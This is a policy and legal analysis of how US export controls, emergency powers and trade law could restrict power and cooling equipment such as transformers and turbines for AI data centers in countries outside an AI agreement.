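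Section 4812(a)(2) covers the activities of Americans anywhere in the world, but only if they relate to specific nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Section 4813(d) mentions installation, maintenance, repair and overhaul, but only for the weapons and nuclear projects on that list. Congress evidently chose not to cover maintenance of ordinary equipment.

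Suppose an American engineer flies to the haven and uses local tools and Japanese spare parts to inspect a Japanese-built turbine. If the turbine powers a commercial data center and nothing subject to the EAR changes hands, ECRA probably gives BIS no basis for requiring a license. BIS could require one if the engineer brings American parts, carries diagnostic software on a laptop or teaches the local staff controlled repair methods, because those are exports of items or technology. It could also require one if the data center works for the haven's intelligence service.

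BIS could narrow the gap for new equipment. ECRA lets it attach conditions to licenses, so it could approve a turbine for a hospital's power plant on the condition that the manufacturer stop servicing it if the electricity went to a data center instead. Such conditions would not cover turbines that reached the haven before a license was required.

Cloud computing is a similar gap. BIS has said in advisory opinions since 2009 that its authority does not cover cloud services, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank. A Chinese company barred from buying an AI chip may therefore be able to rent the same chip in a foreign data center. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access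 to controlled items. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a separate version, went to the banking committee in December 2025.

Neither bill would obviously help with turbines. The House bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of sensitive items, but turbine maintenance involves an American working on equipment that a foreigner already owns. To cover that work, Congress would have to add AI havens, or the power plants that serve them, to the list of activities in section 4812. Congress widened that list in 2022, when it expanded the last item from foreign military intelligence services to foreign military, security or intelligence services.

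The government may also read its existing powers broadly. IAPS notes that the letter restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models relied on controls over military-intelligence users and uses, although its requirement applied to foreigners worldwide. Anthropic shut down access to the models, even though it was unclear whether using them remotely counted as an export. A turbine company that received a legally doubtful order about maintenance might likewise obey it rather than spend years in court.

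### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

IEEPA offers a way around the services gap. It lets the President declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The President can then block or prohibit a wide range of dealings with foreigners, including transactions involving any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A turbine owned by a company in the haven is such property, so the President could probably forbid Americans to repair it.

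The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in February 2026, but not in a way that would protect a haven. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the statute does not authorize tariffs. The government had argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that IEEPA lists nine kinds of action, such as blocking and prohibiting, and that raising revenue is not among them. The list expressly includes prohibiting exports.

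Three of the six justices in the majority went further and said that the President needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic and political significance, even in emergencies and foreign affairs. An exporter might use this reasoning against a ban on power equipment, but the comparison with tariffs would be poor. The tariffs applied to nearly all imports, and no earlier President had used IEEPA to impose any. By contrast, IEEPA was the legal basis for the entire system of dual-use export controls after the 1979 act lapsed in August 2001 (Fergusson and Kerr 2012, *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative*). It remained so until Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

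The requirement of an emergency might be harder to meet. A President could call a data center training a dangerous model an extraordinary threat. That claim would be more convincing if dozens of countries had just signed an agreement saying the same, but it would sound strange if American companies were training similar models at home. Once declared, an emergency can last for decades, as the first one under IEEPA has since the Iranian hostage crisis.

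The Supreme Court also noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The United States therefore could not price a haven out of the market with an export duty on transformers. It would have to ban the sales or require licenses.

### The Security Council and domestic shortages

The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 would give the President equally broad powers, but only after the UN Security Council had ordered sanctions. The President could then cut off economic relations between Americans and the target country as far as the Council's decision required. The United States used the act against Rhodesia in the 1960s. However, China, Russia, France, Britain or the United States could each veto sanctions against a haven, so a haven would have good reason to befriend one of them. If the resolution did pass, it would bind every UN member, including supplier countries that had stayed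 out of the AI agreement, which no other route described here can do.

The Defense Production Act is designed for domestic shortages. It lets the President direct scarce materials to uses that promote national defense, a term the act defines broadly enough to include energy production. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to restrict exports of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves. Customs officers detained shipments while the agency decided whether to keep the goods for American use or allow their export.

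The government could try the same with large transformers, which American utilities also find hard to get. But the legal justification would be that Americans needed the equipment, and stopping a transformer bound for the haven while letting an identical one go to Canada would suggest a different motive. (The 2020 rule exempted some destinations, so equal treatment is not strictly necessary.) The justification would also end with the shortage. And Congress has to keep renewing most of the act, which makes it a poor basis for enforcing an agreement meant to last decades.

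An older statute, section 103 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, fitted this equipment better. It allowed the President to restrict exports of fuels and of materials or equipment needed to produce or transport energy, or to build and maintain energy facilities in the United States. A gas turbine or a substation transformer would probably have qualified. But this power too depended on American energy needs, so it would have been poorly suited to punishing a haven. Congress repealed the section in December 2015, in the same spending law that ended the general ban on crude oil exports.

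The 1979 export act included a separate power to control exports of goods in short supply, as Fergusson and Kerr note. ECRA's statement of policy does not list shortage among its purposes, so BIS would do better to describe a transformer ban as a foreign policy control from the start.

### Whether a haven could complain to the WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods among WTO members. Article XI forbids members from banning or restricting exports to one another, including through licensing, but permits export duties. Article XIII requires a member that restricts exports of a product to one country to restrict them similarly to all others. A license requirement that blocked transformers only for the haven would break both rules. A supplier country whose constitution allowed export duties could not tax only exports to the haven instead, because the GATT's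 most-favored-nation rule in Article I also covers export duties.

Article XI does allow temporary export bans to relieve critical shortages of essential products. This exception might cover the Defense Production Act approach for a year or two, if the government treated its allies and the haven alike. A lasting ban aimed at one country would need one of the GATT's broader exceptions.

#### Protecting life and health

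Article XX permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions. Members of an AI agreement could argue that the haven's models might kill people far beyond its borders. They would have to show that withholding transformers helped prevent such deaths. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on retreaded tires, the WTO's Appellate Body asked whether the ban made a material contribution to its goal. If the haven could buy the same transformers from a country outside the agreement, withholding them might fail that test.

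The other problem would be discrimination. The haven could point to data centers inside the agreement that used the same chips and ask why only its own were dangerous. Members would have a good answer if their data centers were subject to inspections and limits that the haven had refused. A WTO dispute over shrimp offers some encouragement. The United States had banned imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles. It lost in 1998 because it had applied the ban unfairly, but won in 2001 after making its rules more flexible and trying seriously to negotiate. Supplier countries would therefore be wise to offer the haven membership on reasonable terms before cutting it off.

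#### National security

Article XXI allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms or goods supplied to a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph allows action under the UN Charter to keep the peace, so Security Council sanctions would also solve the trade-law problem.

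The United States has long maintained that each country judges for itself whether Article XXI applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on its goods crossing Russia by road and rail. The panel set out roughly these steps:

1. The panel decides for itself whether one of the listed circumstances exists. An emergency in international relations means armed conflict, a latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
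2. The member defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the member has to explain them.
3. The measure must have at least a plausible connection to those interests.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly met the first test and the connection was plausible. But Teter stresses that the panel also warned members against "relabeling trade interests" as security interests to escape their obligations.

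Later panels applied the exception more strictly. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible link between it and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminum because a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel that month rejected American labeling rules for goods from Hong Kong, saying that an emergency meant a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between countries.

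Under these rulings, a peaceful haven with a commercial data center would have a fair chance of winning a challenge to the controls. Its relations with the supplier countries might be strained but not close to collapse, and its transformers would not supply an army. The suppliers' case would be stronger if the haven were training models for its armed forces, or if intelligence showed that it had nearly completed a model capable of causing a catastrophe. In the latter case, members of the agreement might already be discussing military action against the data center, and an emergency would be hard to deny.

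Good faith might be easier to show than an emergency. Teter doubts the motives behind the American rule on affiliates of listed companies because the United States suspended it in return for China easing its limits on rare-earth exports. A government that dropped its transformer ban in exchange for a trade deal would invite the same criticism. Dropping the ban because the haven had joined the AI agreement would instead be evidence of good faith, since the ban was meant to get the haven to join.

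China's challenge to the American chip controls could have clarified much of this, because it concerns technology with both civilian and military uses. China requested WTO consultations in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement. China did not ask for a panel in the next two years, so the dispute produced no ruling in that time on whether AI capability counts as an essential security interest.

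#### What a victory would be worth

A haven that won its case before a WTO panel might gain little. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing it. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong decisions. The European Union, Japan and China have joined a substitute appeal system, so they would find it harder to escape a ruling if the haven had also joined.

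The usual remedy is permission to retaliate against the losing country's trade, which helps large economies more than small ones. Antigua and Barbuda, a haven for online gambling, won a WTO case in 2005 against American restrictions on that business. Arbitrators later allowed it to withhold intellectual-property protections worth $21 million a year, but the United States still did not change its law to comply. An AI haven with rich gas fields would have more leverage, which it would probably use through diplomacy long before a WTO panel ruled.

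Exporters could not enforce the GATT in American courts either. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it provided that federal law would prevail in any conflict and barred private parties from suing over violations. WTO law could affect an ordinary lawsuit only through the rule of interpretation that Teter relies on.

Supplier countries that wanted a firmer legal basis for their controls could ask the WTO for a waiver. The Kimberley Process, which certifies that rough diamonds do not finance rebel armies, is a close precedent. Its participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, and in 2003 the WTO waived the GATT rules that this might break. Three-quarters of the members can grant a waiver by vote, but they normally act by consensus, which would let the haven or its friends object.

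The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer operated without a WTO waiver. It banned trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries that had not joined, and no country challenged this at the WTO. Parties also had to stop subsidizing, insuring or lending money for exports of production equipment to those countries, but they did not have to ban the sales. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to turbines and transformers. Withholding export credit would not break Article XI, and a haven without enough cash might struggle to finance a 300 MW power plant.

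## How can the United States restrict goods that are on no control list?

BIS has four ways to require a license for a transformer that is not on its control list. It can restrict a particular use, add the buyer to the Entity List, tell a single exporter by letter that it needs a license, or require licenses for a list of customs codes when the goods are going to a particular country. It has used all four on ordinary commercial goods since 2022. Under the rules in force in December 2026, however, an American factory could still ship a transformer without a license to a commercial data center in a country that is not under embargo.

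### Rules about chip plants and supercomputers

The broadest of these end-use rules concerns chip plants in China. Section 744.23(a)(2)(i) of the EAR (2025 text, in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*) requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it will help develop or produce chips at a plant that makes advanced chips in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. This covers EAR99 goods and, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023), even EAR99 know-how for installing or repairing equipment, if the know-how is for use in making chips at such a plant.

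BIS also reads "facility" to include parts of the site beyond the clean room, and the EAR's definition, quoted in BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), covers a building "or outdoor area". A transformer in a chip plant's own substation might therefore need a license. But BIS's answers deal with tools, parts and know-how, not power supply, so an exporter could argue that a transformer only delivers electricity and takes no part in production. Few exporters would rely on that argument without asking BIS first.

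Paragraph (a)(1), on supercomputers, covers more uses but far fewer goods. It applies to the operation, installation, maintenance and repair of a supercomputer in the same countries. A supercomputer needs transformers to operate, but the paragraph requires a license only for chips, computers, and electronic assemblies and components that fall under certain ECCNs. So a transformer for a chip plant in Shanghai may need a license while an identical one for a nearby supercomputer center does not. Some network switches for the center might need a license, because the ECCNs include those for switches that encrypt traffic, and such a switch could arguably count as an "electronic assembly".

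BIS could bring transformers into the supercomputer rule by changing a few words. Its experience with a neighboring paragraph may help explain why it has not. As first written in October 2022, that paragraph required a license for any item, including EAR99 goods, that would help China develop or produce chipmaking equipment. That could cover the screws and tubing in an unfinished machine. One company feared that it would lose its main advantage over foreign competitors, fast delivery, while it waited for licenses.

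In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS agreed that this provision was "overbroad" and limited it to goods on the control list. One reason it gave was that buyers could get EAR99 goods from several sources. Transformer manufacturers would make the same complaint, with some justification. Their case would be weaker during a shortage, because buyers could not easily turn to foreign factories whose order books were full.

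The chip-plant rule also depends heavily on what the exporter knows. If the exporter cannot tell whether a plant makes advanced chips, it needs a license only for certain goods, software and technology in Category 3 of the control list, so it could ship the transformer without one. Companies complained to BIS that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions, and that cautious firms would abandon lawful sales. BIS shared the concern about lost sales, but said that a similar problem with its military end-user rule had shrunk after it published more guidance.

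Even an exporter that needs a license might get one. Applications for China normally face a presumption of denial, but BIS reviews them case by case if a foreign-made product performs the same function and does not need a license. A South Korean transformer would often meet that test.

### Rules about AI training and data centers

The policy statement on AI training that BIS (2025) issued on May 13, 2025 describes three activities that might need a license:

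- exporting chips and "commodities subject to the EAR" to a data-center company that will use them to train models for parties headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country;
- transferring such goods within a country for the same purpose;
- supporting the training as a "U.S. person", for example under a service contract.

All three depend on knowledge that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement's examples are advanced chips and products containing them. But the weapons rules it is based on, which BIS summarizes in section 744.1, could also cover an electrical transformer if its manufacturer knew it would power the training of a missile-design model.

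It would be hard to prove that a manufacturer knew this. The manufacturer sells to a utility, which sells electricity to a data center, which rents computers to a developer, which trains a model that someone else may eventually use for a weapon. The manufacturer would need "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that this chain ended in a forbidden use, but a transformer salesperson normally has no reason to ask about a data center's customers. The statement would not apply at all if the haven's developers were ordinary European or American companies.

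The warning signs that BIS published at the same time would not help much either. They warn chip exporters about data centers that lack enough power for their chips, but a transformer exporter would need to look for the opposite, such as a small town that orders a 1 GW substation.

BIS went further in November 2026 by issuing a rule on remote access to chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that the rule narrows the agency's old exemption for cloud services without ending it. The rule regulates what happens to the hardware, so BIS did not have to wait for the bills in Congress. According to the BIS announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

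The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter now needs a license for advanced chips and servers if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for AI chips. That equals 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count together toward the threshold.

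Two features of the rule would be useful for power equipment. It applies to changes of use after the original export, even if the current owner of the chips had nothing to do with that export. It also applies wherever the data center is, so moving the building to a friendlier country does not avoid the rule. But BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, and commits BIS to reviewing license applications case by case.

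Section 744.24 covers only advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It does not cover transformers, turbines or chillers, and ordinary network switches lack the processing performance to qualify. Because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, it would also miss an American developer that moved to a haven to escape an AI agreement.

Simply adding transformers to the rule would work badly because the threshold is too low. 760 H100s and their servers use about 1 MW, so one medium-voltage transformer could supply two data centers of that size. Manufacturers would have to investigate the buyers of equipment that shopping malls also use, and they could not calculate a data center's processing performance from an order for electrical equipment.

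The same document contains a warning to governments. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and BIS lists the consequences it will consider:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign parties involved in the evasion.

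This is the closest thing in current US policy to a penalty for being a haven, though the penalty is for tolerating Chinese evasion, not for refusing to join an AI agreement. Only the threat of listings and export bans clearly covers power equipment.

### The Entity List

The Entity List avoids most of the problems with knowledge requirements, because exporters can look up a party's name. A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from the Defense, State and Energy Departments and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. According to BIS's *Commerce Expands and Aligns Restrictions with Allies and Partners* (2023), the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

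A data-center company that trained models in defiance of a major AI agreement would probably meet this test if the United States supported the agreement. The facts would also be fairly easy to find, since the company would need customers and might well advertise.

Companies generally prefer this approach to end-use rules. When exporters asked for a list of the chip plants that section 744.23 covered, BIS answered that it also preferred to use the Entity List where possible. But it said the list would never be complete, so exporters would still have to investigate customers that were not on it.

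A listing can also be more flexible than a total ban. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain that each listed party has its own license requirement, so BIS could require a license for everything a company buys, or perhaps only for large transformers and turbines. License applications usually face a presumption of denial. Under its *License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS can also list an address, which might help if a data center's operators kept changing their company's name.

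The requirement applies only when the listed company is a party to the transaction. According to BIS, the parties may include the purchaser, an intermediate consignee such as a freight forwarder, the ultimate consignee and the end-user. A listed data-center company therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a dealer buy a transformer for it. BIS (2020) wrote all of these roles into the regulation, although its notices had typically described the requirement that way since 2008.

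If a data center buys its electricity from a public utility that purchases, installs and operates the transformer, the utility is the end-user in the ordinary sense, so listing the data center would not affect the transformer's sale. BIS could list the utility instead, but it would need to explain why a public electricity company threatened US interests. The utility's contract to supply the data center might be reason enough.

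A listed company could also try to buy through an affiliate. In September 2025 BIS wrote a rule that extended listings to affiliates at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed developer could set up a new subsidiary to own a haven's cooling plant. The sale would still need a license if the parent was the real end-user, but the exporter might not find that out.

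The committee can add a company to the list by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove one. That could be awkward if the listing was meant to persuade a haven to join an agreement, because a single department could keep the haven's companies on the list after it had joined.

### Letters to individual companies

An is-informed letter is the fastest of the four. Under section 744.23(b), BIS can notify a company that it needs a license for a particular export to a particular end-user because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to one of the uses described in that section. BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Once notified, the company knows about the requirement, so there is no dispute over whether it should have noticed warning signs.

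This paragraph covers any item subject to the EAR, even for uses where the main rule covers only chips and computers. BIS could therefore stop a transformer going to a Chinese supercomputer center by writing to its American manufacturer, although paragraph (a)(1) does not mention transformers. It could not use the same paragraph for a data center in a haven outside Macau and Country Group D:5. There it would need another catch-all rule, a new rule for havens, or a broad reading of its power under ECRA to notify individual companies.

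#### Forty days without ethane

In 2025 BIS used such notices to stop a large trade in ethane, an everyday commodity. Chemical plants turn ethane, a component of natural gas, into ethylene, which is used to make many plastics. China bought 227,000 barrels a day from the United States in 2024, almost half of all American ethane exports, according to Enterprise Products Partners' *BIS Issues Notice of Intent to Deny Applications for Licenses* (2025). Two terminals handled all of the trade with China. Enterprise, a pipeline company, owns one, and Energy Transfer owns the other.

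On May 23, BIS informed Enterprise that it needed a license, effective immediately, to send ethane or butane of at least 95% purity to China. BIS later withdrew the requirement for butane. Energy Transfer also received a notice about ethane. Both companies reported that the reason given was an unacceptable risk of military use.

Enterprise asked for emergency permission to ship three cargoes of ethane totaling about 2.2 million barrels, a little over a week of American ethane exports to China. On June 3, BIS announced it intended to refuse. Enterprise had 20 days to respond, and the refusal would become final after 45 days unless BIS told the company otherwise.

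The trade stopped at once, with the last shipment to China leaving on May 23 (US Energy Information Administration [EIA], 2025). By June 16, seven very large ethane carriers, nearly a quarter of the world's fleet, were stalled along the Gulf Coast, two of them loaded with almost a million barrels each. Two ships that normally supplied China had gone to India instead. Some Chinese plants could use other raw materials, but those that could use only ethane, such as Satellite Petrochemical's, had already shut down because they had no other source of imports. EIA cut its forecast of American ethane exports by 80,000 barrels a day for 2025 and 177,000 for 2026.

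Then BIS dropped the requirement. Bloomberg Law's *US Lifts Rules for Ethane Exports to China, Producers Say* (2025) cites filings that both companies made on July 2, 40 days after the first notice. EIA had suggested in June that trade negotiations with China might lead to looser rules.

The ethane case shows that BIS can call a plastics ingredient a military risk and stop its export within a day. BIS could just as easily describe a transformer for an AI data center as a military risk. But the ethane letters worked because two companies controlled every shipment and the buyers had no other supplier. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so to block transformers BIS would have to write to every American manufacturer and dealer that might fill the haven's order, and the haven could still buy from Asia.

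Gas turbines are a better target for letters. GE Vernova and Solar Turbines supplied all ten turbines planned for Stargate Abilene, so letters to those two companies could have stopped that order. A haven could still try foreign manufacturers, though they may have long waiting lists.

The speed of the reversal is also a weakness, because a haven that expected the United States to trade the restriction away within weeks might wait, since a data center takes much longer than that to build.

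### Country-wide lists by customs code

The broadest approach is to require licenses for whole classes of goods going to a particular country, whoever the buyer is. The United States did this to Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. It listed the goods by their HTS codes, the numbers customs officers use, and gradually added more. On May 19, 2023, BIS added every remaining six-digit code in chapters 84, 85 and 90 of the tariff schedule, which brought the list to more than 2,000 entries.

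Chapters 84 (machinery), 85 (electrical equipment) and 90 (instruments) of the Harmonized System cover practically everything discussed here. The codes are the same worldwide to six digits, and some separate equipment by size.

| Equipment | Customs code | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 8504.23 | Liquid-filled, above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes (about 10 MW) |
| Medium-voltage transformers | 8504.22 | Liquid-filled, from 650 to 10,000 kilovolt-amperes |
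| Gas turbines | 8411.82 | Above 5 MW, except turbojets and turboprops |
| High-voltage switchgear | 8535 | Equipment for more than 1,000 volts, including fuses and surge protection |
| Diesel generators | 8502.13 | Above 375 kilovolt-amperes |
| Chillers | 8418.69 | Chillers along with other refrigeration equipment |
| Network switches | 8517.62 | Many kinds of equipment for sending and receiving data |

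An exporter of any of these goods to Russia or Belarus needs a license whether or not it knows anything about the buyer, which makes the rule simple to follow. ArentFox Schiff's *Stopping Just Short of the Kitchen Sink, USG Requires Licenses for Exports* (2023) notes that exporters no longer have to check whether their particular code is on the list. The law firm is more critical of the rule's breadth, since the chapters also include dishwashers, microwaves, contact lenses, hearing aids and pacemakers. BIS refuses most applications, and even a Western company leaving Russia would need a license to sell its office equipment there.

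Copying the Russian list for a haven would be excessive, because it covers goods, such as hearing aids, that are not used to train AI models. But BIS does not have to list whole tariff chapters. It could list only codes 8504.23 and 8411.82 for one country, which would cover the large transformers and turbines and leave out nearly everything a household or clinic buys. This would also avoid the difficulty of writing a control-list entry for transformers, because customs officials have already defined them.

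As with a control-list entry limited to the haven, BIS would have to review applications one at a time to separate the data center's orders from everyone else's. A dishonest exporter could also enter the wrong code or send the goods through a neighboring country. The Russian list is part of a coordinated response by the United States and its allies to an invasion. Treating a peaceful country the same way would be a serious diplomatic step, even with only two codes on the list.

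### A utility orders 40 transformers

Suppose a haven's public utility orders 40 large transformers from an American factory, 34 to replace old equipment and serve growing towns, and six for a new substation that feeds an AI data center. If each can carry 250 MW, the six can together carry 1,500 MW, more than three times the computing load at Abilene in March 2026. The utility will own and operate all 40, the data center will train commercial models, and the haven is not under an embargo.

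| Route | What triggers the license | What the exporter must know | Transformers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current end-use rules | A forbidden use, such as military intelligence | That the use is at least highly probable | None; the six if they power such a use |
| Entity List, data center listed | The listed company is a party to the sale | Nothing; the listing is enough | None; the six if the company buys or operates them |
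| Entity List, utility listed | The utility is a party to the sale | Nothing; the listing is enough | All 40 |
| Is-informed letter | BIS notifies the factory | What the notice requires | The six or all 40, as BIS chooses |
| Customs-code list for the haven | The code and the destination | The code and the destination | All 40 |

Even if BIS can find a legal basis for a letter covering only the six transformers meant for the data center, the utility could easily get around it. It could accept the other 34, install six of them at the data center and keep some old transformers running in the towns for a few more years. If all 40 are the same model, nobody at the factory could even tell which six were meant for the data center.

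The utility could power the data center without lying about where the new transformers will go. It could connect the data center to an existing substation, then use the new transformers, as promised, to restore supply to the towns that substation had served. Chips are easier to control in this respect, because installing a chip in a hospital's computer does not free another one to train a model.

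Stopping all 40 transformers would prevent this, at least until the utility found another supplier, but it would also leave the towns with old transformers that might fail. That could do real harm in a country with a weak grid, and the government hosting the data center would be able to make a persuasive case that foreigners were cutting off power to hospitals.

### An end-use rule for power and cooling

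BIS would do better to write a new rule that borrows from existing ones. An exporter would need a license for certain equipment if it knew that the equipment would help supply power or cooling to a large AI data center in a country that the United States and its partners had identified as a haven. The rule would apply wherever the developer was headquartered, since the problem is that the data center is outside the agreement.

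The list of equipment should be short. BIS could start with large transformers, large gas turbines, high-voltage switchgear and industrial chillers, identified by customs code and size. A rule covering "any item subject to the EAR" would be simpler to write, but it would also restrict cables, pipes and paint, and the 2023 retreat over EAR99 goods suggests that BIS would soon have to narrow it.

BIS should measure the size of a data center in megawatts, because a transformer manufacturer can estimate power much more easily than processing performance. A threshold of 10 MW would match the level at which BIS already tells chip exporters to be more careful, and would exclude most small business data centers. A higher threshold, perhaps 50 MW, would create less work for exporters, but a developer could then stay under it by dividing its computers among several smaller sites. BIS could respond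 by counting linked data centers together, as section 744.24 does.

The rule's weak point would still be what the exporter knows, so it should not depend on the utility volunteering information. It could require every buyer of listed equipment in a designated country to sign a statement identifying the substation, its main customers and their expected demand. If the buyer refused, the exporter would have to apply for a license.

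The rule would also have to deal with substations that serve both a data center and a town. BIS faced a similar problem with chip plants that had both restricted and unrestricted production lines. It decided that one restricted line brings the whole building under the rule, but that other buildings on the same campus are assessed separately if the exporter investigates carefully enough. Applying that approach strictly to substations would block equipment a hospital needs because the hospital shares a connection with a data center. It would be fairer to approve enough capacity for the hospital and the town and refuse the rest.

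To catch the utility that reshuffles its old equipment, officials would have to look at the whole grid. They could compare the capacity of all 40 transformers with the growth in demand from everyone except the data center. But BIS would see the whole order only if all 40 needed a license, so the end-use rule would probably have to be combined with a short list of customs codes that require a license for export to the haven. Exporters would have to apply for anything on the list, and BIS would use the end-use rule to decide which applications to refuse.

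The humanitarian exceptions would then matter a great deal, because most of the applications would be for ordinary uses:

- A utility could replace a failed transformer or turbine with one of the same capacity without waiting for a license, if the exporter reported the sale and the utility proved that the old unit no longer worked.
- BIS would presume approval for equipment serving hospitals, water supply, sewage treatment and heating.
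- It would also approve equipment for the general public's electricity needs, with limits on how much of the capacity could serve a data center.
- Parts needed to prevent a fire, an explosion or a dangerous leak would be exempt, even at the data center itself.

Regulators would also need to address waiting times for licenses. BIS told companies in 2023 that they could apply before they had a purchase order and that licenses generally last four years. A utility with a legitimate expansion plan could therefore get approval for several years of purchases at once. Utilities should not have to wait for a license to make emergency replacements, because a city cannot go without electricity in the meantime.

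The haven could abuse any exception. Under the May 2025 policy statement, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in end use as well as a change in end user. The utility would therefore need a new license to move an approved transformer from a town to the data center, even if it still owned the transformer. A transformer that weighs a couple of hundred tons is difficult to move secretly, and inspectors could check its serial number. Changing which customers a substation supplies is much easier to hide, so license conditions should require the utility to share meter readings.

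BIS could punish a violation by refusing later licenses or adding the utility to the Entity List. In May 2023 it listed an Armenian and a Kyrgyz company for preventing checks on how they used American goods and for creating a risk of diversion to Russia. Listing a utility would be a harder decision, because the data center would already have its six transformers, which could run for decades, and the utility's other customers would need the next delivery most.

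## Can US rules reach equipment made in other countries?

US rules can reach some equipment made in other countries. But under the rules in force in 2026, a Korean transformer or a German turbine going to an ordinary buyer in a haven is nearly always outside US jurisdiction. BIS could change that by putting the buyer on the Entity List with a particular footnote, or by writing a new rule for the haven. It would not need permission from the Korean or German government, though it might struggle to make manufacturers in those countries comply.

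The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the EAR, as it stood in April 2026) covers even goods only passing through the United States, so a Korean transformer that changed ships in Houston would be subject to the EAR. New equipment that goes straight from a foreign factory to the haven normally comes under US jurisdiction only through the de minimis rule or a foreign direct product rule.

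### Counting American parts

The de minimis rule covers a foreign-made item when its controlled US content is worth more than a set share of the whole item. The exporter calculates that share as follows:

controlled US content (%) = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the finished item × 100

Under section 734.4, the limit is 25% for most countries. It falls to 10% for Country Group E:1, which the United States has designated as supporters of terrorism, and Country Group E:2, which is under a unilateral US embargo. An item exactly at the limit stays outside US jurisdiction.

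For a few combinations of US content and destination, the limit is zero, so any amount of that content brings the product under US rules. One example is a foreign-made product that contains certain American military parts and is going to a country in Country Group D:5. No zero limit applies to ordinary transformers, turbines or chillers.

Most of the American parts in this equipment don't count as "controlled". A part counts only if sending it by itself to the equipment's destination would require a license. An EAR99 valve doesn't count in a turbine going to Brazil, because an American company could send the valve there without a license, but it does count in a turbine going to Cuba, because almost every US export to Cuba needs one.

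Foreign-made network switches are more likely to contain parts that count toward the 25% or 10% limit, because some American chips need licenses for many countries. Products with American encryption parts must also meet extra conditions before they can use either limit.

Under the guidelines for the calculation, exporters decide which US parts count as controlled content by looking at license requirements based on the destination, including the special country controls in Part 746 of the EAR. They don't consider Part 744, which contains the end-use rules and the Entity List. If BIS added a haven's data-center company to the Entity List, an American factory would need a license to send it a valve, but the same valve wouldn't count as controlled content in a German turbine sold to that company. An end-use rule for power and cooling equipment would have the same weakness if BIS put it in Part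 744 without an exception.

BIS wrote such an exception for AI chips in November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the new remote-access rule as a "see-through" provision. If the exporter knows of the forbidden use, American advanced chips stay under the rule even after a foreign company builds them into another product, however small a share of the product's value they make up. BIS could do the same for American turbine blades or transformer parts.

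American know-how never counts as US content in a finished machine. If a German factory built a turbine from American drawings using only European parts, the turbine would have 0% US content.

### A turbine with 18 percent US content

In an invented example, a European factory sells a gas turbine for $50 million, including $9 million of American parts, all classified EAR99. Those parts make up 18% of the price, but how much of that counts as controlled depends on how BIS treats the haven.

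| Treatment of the haven | Limit | Controlled US content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 25% | 0% | Outside US jurisdiction |
| Moved to Country Group E:2, but the parts need no license | 10% | 0% | Outside US jurisdiction |
| Part 746 requires a license for the parts, but the haven is not in Group E | 25% | 18% | Outside US jurisdiction |
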